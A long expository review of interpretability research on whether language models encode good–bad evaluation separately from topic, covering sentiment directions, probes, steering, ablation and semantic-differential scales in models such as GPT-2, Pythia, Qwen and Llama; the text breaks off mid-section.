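# Whether language models represent evaluative attitudes separately from topics

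## What it would mean for evaluation and topic to be stored separately

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To predict well, it must track what a passage is about, and often the approval or disapproval the passage expresses, because a film review that opens with contempt seldom ends by recommending the film. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have found internal quantities that track both, but it is less clear whether the two are distinct. A model might have a general measure of good and bad that it applies to a theft, a film and a tax proposal, or it might have only many separate measures, each tied to its own subject.

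Whether a model stores evaluation separately from topic matters to anyone who hopes to learn what the model values by examining its internal representations. If the model represents evaluation in the same way across topics, researchers could locate that representation with film reviews and then use it on topics that nobody thought to ask about. Otherwise, a detector built on film reviews could work perfectly on films and miss everything else. In this report, an evaluative attitude is any representation of something as good or bad, approved or disapproved, preferred or not. The topic is what a text, task or judgment is about, however it is evaluated.

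### Reading and changing hidden states

After each layer, a language model holds a vector for each token, called the hidden state or residual stream. The vector is a long list of numbers (2,048 of them in a small model such as OLMo-2 1B), and the model computes its next word from the hidden state at the last token. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) contains the pair "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The two texts have the same topic and differ only in the last word. Their hidden states differ from that word onward, and the research problem is to find out how much of that difference concerns evaluation and how much concerns the two particular words.

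A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to take a difference of means, for example by averaging the hidden states of many favourable sentences about films and of many hostile ones, then subtracting the hostile average from the favourable one. Projecting a new sentence's hidden state onto this direction gives a number that should be high for praise and low for condemnation. Another way is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts the property from hidden states. A linear probe's learned weights also form a direction.

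A successful probe shows only that the information is present, since the rest of the network may never use it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening in the network. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Adding a condemnation direction midway through a positive review, for example, should make the continuation negative. Ablation removes a component of the network, or the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction. If the model relied on what was removed, it should lose some of its ability to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run into another. A researcher might record one component's activity in a run on "great" and insert it into a run on "terrible". If the model then predicts a favourable ending, that component carried some of the evaluation.

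### Evaluation and description

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) call a representation evaluative if it encodes, for a given context, how favourable an object is from the model's standpoint. They contrast this with a representation of one of the object's descriptive properties. Their example is ice cream, which a model may represent as good or as cold. Unlike its coldness, whether the ice cream is good depends on who is judging and when.

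Evaluation is hard to distinguish from description in tests because descriptions predict evaluations. If a model reliably prefers ice cream to soup, a probe that detects only coldness will predict its preferences fairly well. Gilg and colleagues therefore require that a candidate representation of evaluation predict preferences across many objects and contexts, that its response to an object change when the model's evaluation of that object changes, and that steering along it alter what the model chooses. The second requirement does the most to separate evaluation from description. If the model is told to play someone who loathes ice cream, a coldness detector should give the same reading for ice cream as before, while a measure of goodness should give a lower one.

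Even this test cannot fully separate evaluation from description, because an instruction to loathe ice cream is itself text with describable features, and Gilg and colleagues concede that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, raises a subtler possibility. A system could represent "this action leads to food", a purely descriptive fact that correlates closely with what the system pursues. A sufficiently elaborate description may pass for an evaluation on most tests devised so far. The two would then differ only in how the rest of the network uses the representation, which only an intervention can reveal.

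### Whose attitude it is

Gilg and colleagues' definition concerns what is favourable *to the model*. Most experiments on evaluation in language models concern something else, and some of the apparent conflict between their results arises because they measured the attitudes of different parties.

Events can be good or bad without anyone taking a position on them. Valence, in the bare sense, is this positive or negative character of what a text describes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) gave three models prompts containing good or bad news and checked whether their responses leaned positive or negative to match. They did for 79 to 95% of the prompts, depending on model and condition.

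An author's or a character's attitude is different, because two people can feel differently about one event. Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". A single valence for the gala can't yield both answers, so the model must link each attitude to a name to get them right.

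Another kind of evaluation is the verdict a model gives when asked to judge. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and compared the probabilities of answers like "justified" and "wrong". A verdict can differ from the author's attitude, as when a model condemns a theft that a story celebrates. It can also differ from the valence of events, so Liga and colleagues included 58 pairs of phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. A component that responds to those phrases as strongly as to a theft cannot be specific to judging conduct.

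Finally, there are the model's own choices. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in answer to general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they picked, so choosing a task at least meant having to do more work of that kind.

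Models' stated values do differ from the values implied by their choices, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the answer format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, from abstract comparisons between values and from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When a model had to pick a side every time, the two rankings could agree poorly; for Llama-3.1-405B the rank correlation was about 0.2. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons raised that figure to about 0.7, because the weak and arbitrary answers dropped out. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because they gave those answers so often that few real choices remained to rank. A claim about whether a model's stated values match its choices therefore means little unless it specifies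 the answer format.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated several of these attitudes in one design. They took a valence direction from short first-person passages about states such as contentment or dread. A model then wrote, over twelve turns, about its experience of two places with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and finally chose one to continue in. In the stricter of two versions, the model wrote every passage without steering. The researchers then ran the finished transcript through the model again, adding the valence direction only while it processed the passages on one zone, and switched the steering off before the choice. The text was the same in all conditions, so its valence could not explain any difference in the choice. They measured the log-probability of choosing the steered zone minus that of choosing the other, and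 compared it with an unsteered run of the same transcript. This measure rose and fell with the sign and strength of the steering, robustly in five of the seven models.

A follow-up complicates reading this as evidence of the model's own liking. When the passages described another person's visit, the effect stayed about the same size. The models' predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone shifted just as much. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represent the induced valence as a property of the zone that applies to whoever is choosing. A direction can therefore control a model's choices while representing something closer to "that is a good place" than to "I like it there".

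### One direction, many, or a mixture

Researchers can compute a separate good-minus-bad difference of means, dᵢ, for each topic i, such as praise minus condemnation for films, decent minus indecent acts for conduct, and welcome minus unwelcome proposals for taxes. If the model uses one evaluative direction for every topic, all the dᵢ point the same way. If it uses a different direction for each topic, the dᵢ point in unrelated directions. Each dᵢ might also combine a component that all topics share with a component specific to topic i.

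The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) names the three arrangements, but for moral categories instead of topics. In *collapse*, the average cosine is near 1. In *isolation*, it is near 0. In *integration*, it is in between, and the cosines follow a pattern.

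The mixed case deserves working through in numbers, because intuition misleads here. Let

dᵢ = g + uᵢ,

where g is the shared component and uᵢ the part peculiar to topic i. Assume that the uᵢ are at right angles to g and to one another, that g has length a, and that every uᵢ has length b. The product of two topics' differences is then a², because all the other terms vanish, and each difference has squared length a² + b². So

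cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = a² / (a² + b²).

Now pool n topics, with equally many good and bad examples from each. The difference of means over the pool is the average of the dᵢ. The average keeps g whole, but the local parts point in n unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a remainder of squared length b²/n. Hence

cos(average, g) = 1 / √(1 + b²/(n·a²)).

Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The average cosine between the six directions was about 0.26. By the first formula, b²/a² is therefore 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. The shared component makes up 26% of each direction's squared length, and any one direction has a cosine of 0.51 with it. The average of all six directions has a cosine of about 0.82 with the shared component,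 and averaging over twenty such topics would raise this to 0.94.

A probe trained on many topics can therefore look general even when most of each topic's good-minus-bad difference is specific to that topic. Along the six-topic average, good and bad examples of a seventh, unseen topic would lie 0.82a apart, compared with a along the shared component itself. If the spread within each class is small compared with 0.82a, the probe will sort the new topic almost without error, even though it captures only about 42% of the length of that topic's good-minus-bad difference. A researcher who trained on one topic and tested on another would get a separation of 0.51a from the same hidden states, and might well report that the model has no general evaluation at all.

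The figure of 0.26 is not a constant of nature, and it depends on what the researcher subtracts from what. Reblitz-Richardson built six comparison probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, number and sentiment, in exactly the same way, and their average cosine was 0.013. When six non-moral concepts all had the same pool of neutral sentences as their contrast, the average rose to 0.53, because every direction then included a common step away from neutral text. Under the assumptions above, these values imply very different things about a pooled direction:

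| Average cosine between topics | One topic's cosine with the shared component | Average of 6 topics | Average of 20 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 (matched non-moral probes) | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.26 (six moral categories) | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 0.53 (non-moral, one neutral pool) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The moral figure has two limitations. Each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, so some of the part calculated as local is sampling noise, though in the middle and late layers probes retrained on resampled pairs mostly kept a cosine above 0.8 with the originals. The more serious limitation is that the probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not good acts from bad. What the six directions share may be moral salience, the fact that a text concerns morality, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether it is specific to morality or belongs to any emotionally charged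 text. The figure is used here to illustrate the arithmetic and does not measure a shared evaluative component.

### Angles, transfer and interventions

"Separately" has at least three testable senses. In the first, which concerns angles, the evaluative directions for different topics nearly coincide, or the direction for good and bad is orthogonal to the directions that encode topic. In the second, a probe for evaluation transfers to unseen topics, so one fitted on films and thefts also works on taxes. In the third, an intervention changes evaluation without changing topic, so a steered film review becomes hostile but is still about the same film. A model might pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

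The angle between two probes is a poor guide to how well they transfer to each other's data, because hidden states vary much more along some dimensions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that its data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still classify every actual text the same way. For probes that detect truth in different domains, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer, while a cosine that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it accounted for 98%. Gilg and colleagues found an extreme case in probes for the preferences of seven personas (characters that a model adopts). The probes' weights had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet every probe transferred to every other persona better than the similarity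 of the personas' preferences would explain.

Failed transfer does not rule out a general direction either. A probe trained on one domain learns whatever mixture of general and local features works in that domain. Several of Ying and colleagues' single-domain probes failed on other domains, but training on all the domains jointly recovered a direction that worked across them. They add that good transfer is compatible with purely local directions also existing, which fits the arithmetic above.

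Reading a property accurately also doesn't guarantee control over it. At the layers they steered, Gilg and colleagues could predict task preferences slightly better for Qwen-3.5-122B than for Gemma-3-27B, but steering shifted Qwen's choices by about 0.06 on a scale where it shifted Gemma's by 0.94. The Qwen trial used only ten pairs of tasks, but the gap is still hard to attribute to chance.

The relationship between angles and the effects of interventions may be the weakest of all. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along every direction that reliably produced its intended behaviour, and each time had another model score all 67 behaviours on their list. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs showed spillover, where steering one property changes the score of another. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had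 effects of opposite sign. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Angles can't explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained 23% of the variation in spillover. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a smaller example in Qwen-3.5 9B, where steering directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on behaviour.

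A successful intervention shows that pushing along a direction is enough to change the evaluation, but there may be other ways to produce the same change. When Gilg and colleagues removed from Gemma's hidden states the direction that steers its choices, about 98% of the choices stayed the same. They suggest that the choice is spread over enough other directions to make up for the missing one, but acknowledge that removing one dimension out of 5,376 may be too small a disturbance.

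### What else can separate good from bad

Every method described so far begins with two groups of texts that are supposed to differ in evaluation. Any other difference between the groups also ends up in the direction.

The most familiar confound is a topic that the model happens to like. If a model prefers mathematics problems to most other tasks, a probe can predict its preferences by detecting mathematics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes two checks. The first is to train the probe on all topics but one and test it on the topic left out. The second is to fit another probe to text embeddings, in which a separate network encodes the content of the tasks, to see how well content alone predicts the preferences. Only the amount by which the original probe outperforms this baseline is evidence that it detects evaluation. The baseline is imperfect, because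 the embedding network may also encode some evaluation.

Cue words in the prompt are another source of error. If a prompt ends in "is morally", a component may react to the word "morally" instead of the act. Liga and colleagues tested every phrase with and without the cue word, and paired their moral phrases with others of the same form about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The features that had looked moral were mostly detectors of "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt.

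The answer word is a closely related confound. At the last token of a question, the model is about to produce its answer, so the hidden state there reflects the coming word as well as the judgment behind it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) takes its difference of means at that token and sorts the examples by the label the model predicts, to capture the model's own belief rather than the correct answer. The two groups therefore differ in answer word by construction. Asking for the same judgment in different words, or reversing which word means approval, helps to separate the judgment from the word. The position of an option can also be a confound. Gilg and colleagues copied the activity at the end of a prompt from one choice between two tasks into another, and in about 31% of cases this reversed the choice even when both tasks had been replaced with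 unrelated ones. In those cases the activity carried something like "take the second option".

Rarity is the hardest of these confounds to notice when reading the text. A language model is trained to estimate how likely a text is, so its hidden states are likely to vary with how unusual the text is. If the favourable reviews in a dataset say "good" and the hostile ones say "execrable", a direction that separates them may reflect how common the words are as much as whether they express praise or blame. Liga and colleagues gave both versions of each phrase the same number of tokens, which controls for length but does not by itself control for rarity. A direct check is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, or to test the direction on pairs in which the favourable wording is rarer.

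## A single direction for positive and negative sentiment

In 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network they trained to generate reviews. As Tigges and colleagues point out, a sentiment neuron implies a linear representation of sentiment, because a neuron's axis is a direction. Radford's network was not a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2023 experiments looked for a sentiment direction in transformers.

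### Finding the direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues worked with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They generated film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". They used 55 of the 85 adjectives to find the direction and the other 30 to test it.

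The researchers used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in the hidden state at the adjective. Two were difference of means and logistic regression, a standard linear probe. K-means sorts the hidden states into two clusters without using labels for which adjectives are favourable, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. Principal component analysis (PCA), which also doesn't use the labels, finds the line along which the hidden states vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping hidden states along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

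In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy estimates of the same direction. That seems right for these adjectives, but every method started from the same words in the same template, so their agreement cannot show that the model uses this direction for anything except films.

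A single sentiment direction means that one line separates good from bad, but the network may still recognise the two in different ways. For example, a model might have one direction p for favourable words and another direction n for hostile ones. Half their difference, y = (p − n)/2, is then a sentiment direction, and half their sum, x = (p + n)/2, marks emotionally charged words of either kind. The two descriptions are equivalent, since p = x + y and n = x − y. Tigges and colleagues did find a direction for charged words.

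### Negation, patching and ablation

The sentiment direction in GPT-2 small does more than detect pleasant and unpleasant words, since its reading for the same word can change with context. In "You never fail", the reading at "fail" starts out negative and turns positive as later layers process the negation. Tigges and colleagues compared the reading at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 for 27 such examples. It reversed in 78 to 100% of them, depending on the method used to find the direction.

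To test whether the model uses the direction, they ran a narrower version of activation patching that copies only the part of the hidden state lying along the direction. They tried this first on the template reviews, then on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that people have labelled for sentiment. For the Treebank, they built 460 pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and equal length, using only phrases that Pythia-1.4B classified correctly.

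| Method | Extreme words in web text read correctly (GPT-2 small) | Negated words reversed (GPT-2 small) | Template reviews flipped (Pythia-1.4B) | Treebank pairs flipped (Pythia-1.4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 78% | 96% | 73% | 15% |
| PCA | 81% | 78% | 73% | 12% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 89% | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 86% | 17% |
| DAS | 86% | 96% | 100% | 53.5% |

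The methods detect sentiment about equally well, but they differ greatly in how much they change the model's answers on real reviews. A random direction flipped 0.6% of the Treebank pairs, so even PCA's 12% is a real effect. DAS has an advantage because only it was trained to produce the effect the test measures, although it was trained on the template and not on the Treebank. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push hidden states outside their normal range. When they let DAS use two or three dimensions instead of one, it flipped fewer Treebank pairs (49% and 39%), apparently because the extra dimensions captured peculiarities of the template.

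Ablation gave the largest effect. The researchers used Treebank reviews that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the above-chance accuracy. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, gives the plain accuracies.

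### How sentiment gathers at commas and names

Commas matter so much, despite being neither good nor bad, because a transformer has components called attention heads that move information from one token to another. Tigges and colleagues traced most of GPT-2 small's processing of the film template to nine heads. Some of them move information from the adjective and the verb to the word "movie" in the last sentence. Later heads then move information from "movie" and the original adjective and verb to the final token, where the model chooses its next word.

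The sentiment direction carries much, but not all, of the information these heads receive from the adjective and verb. When the researchers swapped only the part of that input that lies along the direction, 58% of the predictions reversed, compared with 97% when they swapped everything at those positions.

In the party stories, the model has to track which character loves parties and which hates them, but a position along a good–bad line doesn't show whose attitude it is. Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task, keeps the two attitudes separate by storing them at different places in the text. Suppose the story says that John hates parties and ends with "John feels very". Attention heads at the second "John" and at "feels" attend mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and copy information from it. Other heads read that information from those two words when the model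 predicts "nervous".

Tigges and colleagues checked this by holding the attention patterns fixed and swapping the contents that the heads read. Swapping the words before the comma reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, swapping only the commas by 37%, and swapping both by 75%. Punctuation mattered more as the text grew longer. The full stop after each preference sentence had 0.29 times the effect of the words before it when no filler followed, and 1.15 times their effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant detail about hats and bicycles followed.

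A probe for an attitude must therefore be applied at the right token as well as along the right direction. Averaging over the whole party story would mix John's dislike with the other character's enthusiasm and might detect nothing. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether attitudes to parties and to films share a direction, because the swaps replaced everything the heads read at a position, whatever its direction. The film direction may have carried only some of that information.

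### What happens outside film reviews

The Treebank contains real sentences, but they also come from film reviews. The patching and ablation results above therefore cover only one topic, as does the steering experiment, which began with a favourable review and made the continuation hostile.

For subjects other than film, Tigges and colleagues report only readings of the direction. They projected words from random web pages onto the film direction in GPT-2 small, took the top and bottom 0.1%, and asked GPT-4 whether each word was positive or negative in its context. As the table shows, between 78 and 89% of these readings had the right sign, but they were the most extreme ones, and most words in the middle of the range were neutral. In Pythia, the direction also gave sensible readings for the opening of a Harry Potter novel in French, but the evidence is a page of coloured text that readers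 can judge by eye.

A third test used sentences about a traveller walking to a destination, with an adverb that suggests a good or bad mood. The K-means direction from the film adjectives classified the adverbs with 84% accuracy in the best layer of GPT-2 small and 95% in the best layer of GPT-2 medium. But accuracy was close to 50% in many other layers of GPT-2 medium, including most of the first eight. The same method was almost perfect on unseen film adjectives in nearly every layer of both models, so some of what it learned was specific to the film template.

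Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that models use for different sentiment tasks. They suspect that it could be split into more specific features. Their results fit the mixed arrangement, in which a shared component combines with one specific to each topic, at least as well as they fit a single direction for everything.

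### Good and bad news about the same thing

A better control for topic is to keep the subject fixed and change only whether the news is good. *Negative Before Positive* does this with 100 scenarios from academia, careers and personal life. In one, the user has just been "accepted" into a dream PhD programme. The bad-news version uses "rejected" instead, and a neutral version mentions only an email about the programme. A score compares how likely the model is to begin its reply with words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" or with words such as "noted" and "sorry". A scenario counts as a flip if the good-news version scores higher than the neutral version and the bad-news version scores lower.

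The flip rates were 69% for Llama-3.2-1B, 80% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper compares these with a chance level of 50%, but that baseline is too high. If a model responded only to the topic, its score would move in the same direction both times and never flip. If the two movements were random and independent, the score would flip a quarter of the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence against pure topic detection than the paper claims.

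However, the flip test adds little to the finding that the models usually respond in the right direction. In Llama, good news raised the score in 79% of scenarios and bad news lowered it in 88%. If errors on good and bad news were independent, both responses would be right in about 70% of scenarios (0.79 × 0.88). The same calculation gives 79% and 85% for the two Qwen models. All three figures are within about a percentage point of the reported flip rates.

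The test does not rule out word matching. A system that listed "accepted" as a good word and "rejected" as a bad one would pass the PhD example without any general notion of good news. Some scenarios are harder for such a system, such as a biopsy that comes back "positive", which is bad news, or a contract that was "not renewed". Separate flip rates for such scenarios would be informative, but the paper gives only one rate for each model. The test also scores the model's output, so by itself it does not show how the model represents the news internally.

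The paper's internal evidence comes from activation patching and steering. Patching had its largest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53 to 66% for good news. *Negative Before Positive* takes this as a sign that positive and negative valence are separate processes rather than two ends of one axis. It also offers a simpler explanation, that words like "rejected" and "failed" are easier to recognise from the surface text. Even if the processes are separate, their outputs could lie along the same line in the model's activation space.

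Steering gives some support to a single direction for positive and negative sentiment. On 50 unemotional prompts, adding the direction from neutral to good news made the likely replies more positive in 92 to 100% of cases, and subtracting it made them more negative in 70 to 84%. The direction from neutral to bad news worked much less well, with a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama.

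### A valence axis in fourteen models

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, found a sentiment direction using very short stories instead of reviews. They wrote nine stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. In the anger story a driver cuts you off and laughs, in the disgust story you find mouldy leftovers, and in the joy story an acceptance letter arrives. A language model paraphrased each story 50 times. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each emotion in the second-to-last layer, then used PCA to find the line along which the nine averages differ most. They called this line the valence axis and set its sign so that joy was positive.

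They then scored other texts by projecting them onto the axis, with no further training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-4B reached 0.832 on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The AUC was 0.938 on Yelp reviews and 0.927 on Twitter posts, although these two figures may come from other Qwen models. When the researchers replaced the content words of the stories with invented ones, the Treebank score fell to about 0.52.

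A direction fitted to scenes involving things like mouldy leftovers or an acceptance letter still sorts film reviews fairly well, though such scenes have little in common with film reviews except being pleasant or unpleasant. This is much better evidence of transfer to unseen topics than the film direction provides.

The axis is less universal than the title suggests. Radwan and colleagues used each model's axis to rank descriptions of 28 video clips, then correlated the rankings with viewers' ratings of how pleasant the clips were. The correlations were 0.93 or higher for Mistral-7B and six sizes of Qwen3, between 0.65 and 0.83 for four models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, and below 0.3 for the remaining three. One of those three was Pythia-1.4B, the model in which Tigges and colleagues flipped half of the Treebank pairs, so a low score does not mean that a model lacks a sentiment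 direction. Radwan and colleagues' method may miss it, for example because it reads the second-to-last layer, whereas the film direction transferred best near the middle of the network.

The study also tested how much sentiment lies outside the axis. A linear probe trained on all of Qwen3-4B's hidden-state dimensions reached an AUC of 0.909 on the Treebank. After the researchers removed the valence axis and retrained the probe, it reached 0.907. They conclude that the axis is "not the sole sentiment-bearing direction", but this understates the result, because the probe performed almost as well without the axis. Their claim that nine stories match a probe trained on 5,000 labelled sentences is doubtful, because they give that probe's AUC as 0.837 in the main text but 0.951 in an appendix.

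Retraining the probe makes a large difference. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, trained a classifier on normal hidden states and left it unchanged while removing the axis from every token at every layer. Accuracy on the Treebank fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point on average. The two results are compatible because the existing classifier relied on the axis, but a new one could use other directions that carry the same information. Part of the drop may also be an artefact of setting the component along the axis to zero instead of to its average, which could push both positive and negative reviews to one side of the classifier's threshold.

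Radwan also tried steering the models by adding the axis, which made generated text more positive in Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 between the amount added and the text's sentiment. Adding it had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models, even though removing it had done the most damage to a separate classifier that Radwan had trained on a Qwen model. The model itself may rely on other directions when it writes.

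### Sentiment is seldom the main difference within a topic

The film template holds almost everything except sentiment constant, so PCA unsurprisingly finds sentiment there. Real texts about one topic differ in many ways besides sentiment. In *TOPol*, Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025) examined Gemma 3 4B's representations of 9,986 Amazon reviews, half with one or two stars and half with four or five. They grouped the reviews into 14 topics, such as music, religious and political books, and video games.

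Within each topic, an algorithm without access to the star ratings divided the reviews into two groups. After each division, it removed the direction between the groups and divided the reviews again, up to four times in each of 18 layers. Gomez and colleagues kept a direction only if the algorithm also found it in two separate random halves of the topic's reviews. They then compared the directions they kept with the difference of means between high-rated and low-rated reviews.

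Every topic had a direction that matched the star ratings, with a cosine between 0.71 and 0.97. The first division of the reviews produced this direction in only one topic, religious and political books. Four topics needed two divisions, three needed three, and six needed four. Something other than sentiment usually divided the reviews first, so the largest difference within a topic is usually not the model's evaluation of it. Each topic had between 33 and 45 reproducible directions, and across all topics 106 of these were nearly at right angles to the rating direction. One of the 106 separated reviews of computer equipment from reviews of audio and photographic equipment.

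Another of these directions is some evidence against a single sentiment axis, even within one topic. Among how-to and reference books, it separated reviews that used words like "waste" and "money" from reviews that used words like "excellent" and "comprehensive". Both sets of words are evaluative, yet the direction had a cosine of only 0.03 with the topic's rating direction. The finding is tentative because the new direction was clearest in layer 4, while the comparison used layer 16. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the model may represent how useful a reference book is separately from how many stars it gets. They did not intervene along any of their directions, so it is unknown whether the model uses this one.

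They computed a separate high-minus-low rating direction for each of the 14 topics. The cosines between these directions would measure how much of the sentiment direction the topics share, but they do not report those cosines. They report that almost all of their 543 directions, evaluative or not, are nearly parallel at layer 16. They regard this as an artefact of comparing every direction at one layer, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the topics share.

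## What steering one word scale does to the others

A sentiment direction is supposed to be evaluative. Many other directions, such as one from "hard" to "soft", have descriptive names and should carry no information about good and bad. If the hard–soft direction does contain some evaluation, steering the model's representation of something toward "soft" will also move it toward "good". Psychologists found this kind of mixture in people decades before anyone looked for it in language models.

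### Osgood's three dimensions

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as soft–hard, fast–slow and beautiful–ugly. Ratings on different scales are strongly correlated. People who rate a word as soft, for example, also tend to rate it as kind. Osgood's group used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that can account for many correlated measurements, and repeatedly found the same three: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation accounted for the most variation, and the three dimensions appeared in dozens of cultures.

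A single scale can therefore mix evaluation with description, but ratings on many scales contain enough information to separate the two. *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces* did this with personality ratings. Osgood's three dimensions dominated the ratings, but four others remained at right angles to them, and Tzeng calls these "affect-free" descriptive features.

### The same structure in Llama

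In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked for Osgood's structure in the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city". An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The words and 20 of the scales come from a 1958 study, and the survey added 16 scales for social attributes, such as free–unfree. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, leaving 32.

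They then built an equivalent of the survey from each model's hidden states. For every word, they ran four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and all four prompts. For every scale, they chose ten pairs of antonyms (good and bad, great and terrible, and so on) and computed a vector for each antonym in the same way. The scale's direction is the mean vector of the ten words at one end minus the mean vector of the ten at the other. They took the small model's hidden states from layer 8, about 30% of the way through, and the large model's from layer 40, halfway through.

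Projecting a word's vector onto a scale direction gives the model's equivalent of a human rating. Across the 360 words, the correlation between these scores and human ratings was above 0.3 for the weakest scale and above 0.8 for the strongest. The small model's scores matched the human ratings slightly better than the large model's. The words cover many subjects, so a good–bad direction built from ten pairs of general adjectives transfers to topics outside its training, as the valence axis fitted to short stories did. But the scores match what Americans associate with a word, which may differ from what the model favours.

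The scale directions are also related to one another roughly as Osgood's work would predict. When two scales were highly correlated in the survey, their directions had a high cosine. The first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the directions' variance in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. If all 32 directions were at right angles, any three components would account for 3/32, or 9.4%. The first component corresponded closely to good–bad in both the survey and the models. The models' second and third components matched the survey's less well, but the three together spanned a similar space to the survey's three.

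Evaluation is therefore the main thing the 32 directions have in common, though some of this overlap may come from the word lists. Near-synonyms of "beautiful" and "ugly" are mostly words of praise and contempt, so their average difference will include evaluation no matter how the model represents beauty. A stricter design would use antonyms that people find equally pleasant, at least for scales like soft–hard where such pairs exist.

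### Steering one scale and reading another

To find out whether the overlap affects behaviour, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models for word associations. For example, they asked whether the model associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and the model's answer begins "I find piano to be more". They compared the probabilities of "soft" and "hard" as the next word, rescaled to add up to 1. Then they added the direction for a different scale, such as beautiful–ugly, and measured how much the probability of "soft" changed. They did this for all 360 words and every pair of scales, steering in both directions.

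They added the direction only at the two places where the word "piano" occurs. Adding it at the last token as well, where the model is about to produce its answer, might simply have made a word like "soft" more likely, whatever the model represented about pianos. With the change confined to "piano", the answer can shift only if the model uses the altered representation of that word when processing later tokens.

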